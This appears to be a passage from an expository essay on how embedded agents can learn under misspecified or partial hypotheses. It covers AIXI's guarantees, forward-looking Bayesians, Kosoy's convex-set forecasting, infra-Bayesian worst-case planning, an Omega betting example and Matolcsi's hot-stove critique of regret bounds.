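An agent that chooses actions depends on this last kind of prediction, about what would happen if it acted differently. Demski and Garrabrant know of two optimality results for AIXI's actions, neither of which covers a misspecified prior. In the first, the environment is drawn at random from the Solomonoff prior, so AIXI earns the highest expected reward almost by definition. In the second, a version of AIXI that explores by Thompson sampling eventually does nearly as well as possible in any environment that a program with access to random bits can generate.

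The bound on log loss covers only forecasts of what followed the actions the agent took, so it does not fill this gap. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers. The left lever gives a point half the time, as the agent knows. The right lever gives a point 90 per cent of the time, but the agent's prior is split equally between two hypotheses, 10 per cent and 40 per cent. The agent pulls the left lever forever and loses an average of 0.4 points per pull, although its forecasts for that lever are exactly right. Forcing it to explore would not help, because pulling the right lever would only convince it that the figure is 40 per cent. Even then, its log loss would never exceed that of the better hypothesis by more than one bit.

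An agent's actions also affect which data it sees, and so which hypothesis fits best. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study such agents and note that their actions sometimes never converge. Suppose both levers pay half the time, but the agent is sure that one pays 90 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. If it thinks the left lever is the better one, it pulls that lever, finds that it pays about half the time, and concludes that the better one must be on the right. It then pulls the right lever and changes its mind again. It keeps switching forever, always expecting at least 0.7 points from the next pull and earning 0.5 on average.

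## Can an agent learn well from hypotheses that are only partly true?

A person can learn that a hot stove burns without having a theory of the weather. The Bayesian guarantees mostly don't cover such partial knowledge, because they require a hypothesis that gives the right probability to every observation. An agent might not need such a hypothesis if it could learn the parts of its world that it can predict and make no predictions about the rest.

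### Identifying a rule without running it

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* asked whether a learner has to be able to compute its hypotheses. In the commenter's example, someone labels graphs, which are sets of points with some pairs joined by lines. The label is either the size of the largest clique (a group in which every two points are joined) or the size of the largest independent set (a group in which no two are). Nobody knows a fast way to compute either number for large graphs. But a learner that can choose which graph to ask about can find out which rule is being used with one question. It draws n points and joins every pair. The largest clique then has n points and the largest independent set has one, so the learner can tell the rule from the label.

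Like the agent in the Game of Life that works out the law, the learner now knows the true rule but still cannot quickly predict what comes next.

Kosoy bases her reply that such cases are rare on a stronger claim. She finds it extremely implausible that any hypothesis class could meet three conditions at once: people can specify it in practice, an agent can feasibly learn it, and it contains an exact description of the universe. Any two of these are easy to meet. If the universe is computable, the class of all computable environments is easy to specify and contains the universe, but no agent can feasibly learn it. A class that contains only the true universe needs no learning, but nobody knows enough to write it down. The class of coins of unknown bias is easy to specify and to learn, but it does not contain an exact description of the universe.

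She expects all three to conflict. She argues that designers use learning algorithms because they do not know most of what the agent has to find out, so the class has to be very broad. This makes the claim plausible, but it remains a conjecture because no theorem rules out a broad class that an agent could learn through some unknown shortcut.

### Keeping what matters at a distance

If an agent cannot use an exact description of its world, it can look for a good summary. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, John Wentworth argues that most problems of embedded agents reduce to understanding abstraction. He defines abstraction as throwing away information about a system while keeping enough to answer some questions about it reliably. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and water mains but still shows the distance from Times Square to the Metropolitan Museum. A gas law ignores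 the individual molecules, whose random motion disturbs the pressure of a litre of air by only about one part in 10^11.

This works only if useful summaries exist. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth describes an abstraction as a summary of the information in one chunk of the world that is relevant far away. He says that in practice we can choose the chunks so that these summaries are short, and that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does. This is an observation about our world, and it has exceptions. When tiny details have large effects, as in a roulette spin, a short summary gives only the odds.

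Wentworth's proposal is a research programme and has no guarantee like the Bayesian ones. It lists problems to solve, such as working out which questions one can answer with a given map, or how to combine a street map with a map of the water mains before digging up a road.

Wentworth also acknowledges that it remains a problem when the territory responds to a map in a way that makes the map false. If a traffic app sends every driver down the emptiest road, that road fills up. The app could recommend several routes at random, as in a Nash equilibrium, but he has no theory of what the goal of such a map should be. He hopes that one will follow from a theory of ordinary maps. A commenter doubted this, suggesting that beliefs about a world that reacts to them may differ in kind from ordinary probabilities.

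### Adding hypotheses later

An agent whose summaries turn out to be inadequate could add new hypotheses. Standard Bayesianism does not allow this, because a hypothesis outside the original class has a weight of zero forever. In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed several versions of an "open-minded" Bayesian who can add new hypotheses while learning. But de Heide (2021) shows in *Bayesian learning* that none of these versions guarantees convergence to the truth, even after somebody has proposed the true hypothesis.

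An agent may never learn to forecast well if it keeps receiving new hypotheses made to fit the past. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent already considers that possibility. After 100 flips, somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did and will land heads next. The data have probability one under this hypothesis, but only 2^(−100) under the fair-coin hypothesis. Even if the agent assigns the new hypothesis a prior weight of one in a million, it will have nearly all the weight after the agent applies Bayes' rule. When it fails, somebody can propose another, and the agent's forecasts may never settle at one half.

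De Heide's solution is a "forward-looking" Bayesian agent that gives new hypotheses no credit for explaining old data. It scores each new hypothesis as though its past forecasts had been the same as the agent's, so the hypothesis can gain weight only by predicting better from then on. The agent also limits the total weight it can give to new hypotheses.

Suppose the agent reserves half of its initial weight for hypotheses that nobody has proposed yet, and gives each newcomer half of the remaining reserve. The first gets 1/4, the second 1/8 and the third 1/16. If the third is true, the agent's total log loss from the time it is added is at most four bits more than that hypothesis's, by the same reasoning as the usual regret bound.

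As in Putnam's account of science, somebody still has to propose the truth, and the agent needs enough computing time to use it.

### Rules that leave the rest open

Vanessa Kosoy's alternative lets a hypothesis describe only one property of the world. Suppose an agent observes a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered bits may follow a pattern that no program can generate. The agent can represent the rule about the even bits as the set of all probability distributions in which those bits are certain to be 0. Some distributions in the set make the odd bits random, others make them all 1, and the agent does not choose between them.

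In her interview with Filan, Kosoy explained why this differs from putting a prior over the members of the set. Averaging the members always produces a single distribution, so the agent makes definite forecasts about the odd bits, which it was supposed to leave open.

That opinion can do harm. Suppose a Bayesian considers two hypotheses and starts with equal weight on each:

- The even bits are always 0, and the odd bits are fair coin flips.
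- The even bits are 0 with probability 0.8, and the odd bits are always 1.

If the data are 101010..., the first hypothesis is exactly right about the even bits but incurs one bit of log loss on every odd one. The second loses only 0.32 bits per pair. After 20 pairs, the odds favour the second by about 12,000 to one, and the Bayesian's forecast that the next even bit will be 0 stays near 0.8.

The agent can avoid this by restricting the first hypothesis to the even bits. At odd positions, the agent scores the hypothesis as though it had made the agent's own forecast, just as the forward-looking Bayesian scores a new hypothesis on past data. Only the even bits then affect the odds. After 20 pairs, the odds favour the exact rule by 87 to one, and the agent gives a 0 in the next even position a probability of 99.8 per cent. Researchers in online learning use the term "sleeping experts" for hypotheses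 that make forecasts only at certain times.

Kosoy (2017) proves a much more general result in *Forecasting using incomplete models*. Each hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning that any average of two members is also a member. For any countable collection of such sets that meets some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability one to any set in the collection that contains the true environment. This holds even if the unrestricted observations depend on the forecasts.

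The proof uses imaginary gamblers who bet against the forecaster. Each hypothesis has gamblers whose bets would make money if the hypothesis were true and the forecasts violated it. A fixed-point theorem shows that the forecaster can always set its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group make no profit. A gambler with a limited budget can then win only a limited amount, so the forecasts cannot keep violating a true hypothesis.

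This covers rules that sleeping experts cannot express. For example, a hypothesis might be only that each of three possible readings always has a probability of at least 0.1. This holds for any process that an agent observes through a sensor that gives a random reading 30 per cent of the time. The theorem shows that a suitable forecaster exists, but not how much computing time it would need.

### Can an ordinary Bayesian learn the same rules?

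An ordinary Bayesian with a large enough class can learn some partial rules without using sets of distributions. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proves that a rescaled Solomonoff prior learns any computable rule that fixes some of the bits, no matter how the other bits arise. The rescaling is the same one that lets joint AIXI predict copied bits.

The learning can be slow. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) shows that on some sequences in which each even bit copies the one before, the probabilities the prior gives to wrong even bits shrink toward zero but still add up to infinity. The prior eventually gives a probability close to one that the rule will hold next time, but multiplying its forecasts together gives a probability of zero that the rule will hold forever.

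The squares of these errors do have a finite sum, but the known bound on that sum roughly quadruples with each extra bit in the rule's program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much better bound for classification, where the learner predicts a label for each input but not the inputs themselves. For example, telling black-and-white films from colour ones is much easier than predicting the films. If the program that assigns the labels runs within a fixed time limit, the bound grows only about as fast as the cube of the program's length.

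*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) extends the result to rules that involve chance, for a Bayesian with a reflective oracle. Each rule sets lower and upper limits on the probability that the next bit is a 1. Kusum constructs a hypothesis that uses the Bayesian's forecast when it lies within the limits and otherwise moves it to the nearest limit. With the oracle, this hypothesis belongs to the Bayesian's hypothesis class, so the usual bound applies. If the rule and the fixed overhead take 100 bits to describe, then on average the forecasts will be outside the limits by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times.

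A bounded agent has no such oracle, but it can still use sleeping experts, which require little computation beyond running the hypotheses themselves. Any method that forecasts one bit at a time also defines a single probability distribution over whole sequences, so a Bayesian could in principle have started with that distribution as a prior. So for predicting the next observation, sets of distributions are a convenient way to build good priors, but a single prior can do everything they can.

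### A bet against Omega

Sets of distributions matter more when an agent has to act. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a thought experiment with two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega, who knows the answers and can predict the player, chooses which question to ask. The player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

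Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no connection with the right answer. Whichever question he hears, he thinks one of the two answers has a probability of at least one half, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. But if Bob would get either question wrong, Omega asks him one that he will get wrong. Bob would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 per round.

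Ingrid's hypothesis is the set of every distribution Bob might have held, including every way Omega could choose the question. She judges each option by its worst result over that set. Any definite plan for betting has a negative worst case, while declining always gives zero, so she declines.

Bob could learn to decline too if his prior allowed for Omega's trick. Suppose he gives a one-in-a-thousand probability to the hypothesis that he will lose three out of four bets whatever he answers, and otherwise expects to win half the time. Each loss multiplies the odds of this hypothesis by 1.5, and each win halves them. He stops betting once its probability passes about 9.5 per cent, which typically takes around 36 rounds and costs him about $17. If his initial probability had been above that threshold, he would have declined from the beginning.

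Gelb objects that such a Bob has to postulate an odd causal structure, in which his answer affects the truth. Bob can instead treat his answer as evidence, since Omega chose the question by predicting how he would answer, just as an agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence about its twin.

Both players could do better than declining if they had a coin that Omega could not predict. A player who answers by flipping it is right half the time, whichever question Omega asks, and gains $0.05 per round on average. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy leave such strategies out of their theory because an embedded agent cannot rule out that the rest of the world can read or influence its source of randomness.

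### Planning for the worst case

Ingrid follows infra-Bayesianism, the theory Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel. Like a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis can be a set of distributions. The agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, as though an adversary picked the worst distribution in each set. Kosoy and others call this adversary Murphy.

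The agent also has to remember the rewards it could have received in events that did not happen. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy give an example in which an agent sees a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, it gets 1 point for naming the side it saw. In the other, it gets half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 point for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

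Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens, which guarantees an average of 0.5 points. Saying "heads" after heads would guarantee only 0.25. But if the agent sees heads and ignores the other outcome, both answers have a worst case of zero, so it has no reason to keep to its plan. The theory's update rule therefore carries forward the points that each environment would have given after tails.

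Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small working agent of this kind. In their main test of learning, the agent chooses repeatedly between two levers. One gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the lever that gives rewards more often also occasionally deducts 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky. The table compares it with Bayesians who always choose the lever with the higher expected value.

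| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Worst-case planning protected the agent from a badly chosen prior, but in mostly safe worlds the agent had about a hundred times as much regret as the Bayesian. The experiment also did not test a prior that leaves out the truth. Even the Bayesian that did badly gave risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent, so its prior was realizable. It did badly because it could learn about the trap only by falling into it.

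Aryal and colleagues also tested a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box with money only if it predicts that the agent will leave a second box behind. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The agent handles only small problems whose state doesn't change, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

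### The hot stove

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), David Matolcsi judged the theory's general guarantees "pretty weak". The theorems bound an agent's regret relative to the best worst-case result under each true hypothesis. Matolcsi pointed out that an agent can meet such a bound and still behave foolishly when its world is better than the worst case.

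Suppose an agent has learned that it always loses 1 point by touching a hot stove, and its hypothesis leaves everything else open. It could lose up to 10 points over the rest of the day, but on a day when the sun comes out and it finds a coin, it loses only 8. Suppose its policy is to touch the stove only on days like this. Murphy would never reduce the other losses by 2 points to add a 1-point burn, so the policy's worst case is still a loss of 10 points, the same as for an agent that never touches the stove. The policy therefore has zero regret, and the guarantee allows it.

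More detailed hypotheses would help. If the agent had a hypothesis that explained most of the good weather, touching the stove on sunny days would count as a loss under that hypothesis, and the guarantee would rule it out. One suggestion was to add hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything unexplained. Matolcsi objected that the average must be taken over some period, and that whatever fixed period is chosen, a world whose good and bad spells keep getting longer, like the doubling runs of heads and tails, will eventually violate the limit.

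A defender of the theory replied in the comments that a natural learning algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis recommended it. The defender proposed a stricter standard that would rule out the foolish policy, then withdrew it because several partial hypotheses can be true at once, and there may be no policy that is optimal for all of them. Nobody has constructed a prior that is both rich and practical to compute with, but the defender thought it natural to assume that one is possible, citing the success of simple deep learning algorithms across many domains.

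Researchers have since extended the guarantees. In 2024, Kosoy proved regret bounds for a class of problems in which each action has a set of possible outcome distributions. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy derived bounds for a much wider range of decision problems, although they did not address computing time. These bounds still measure regret against the worst case, so an agent can satisfy them and still touch the stove when conditions are better than that.
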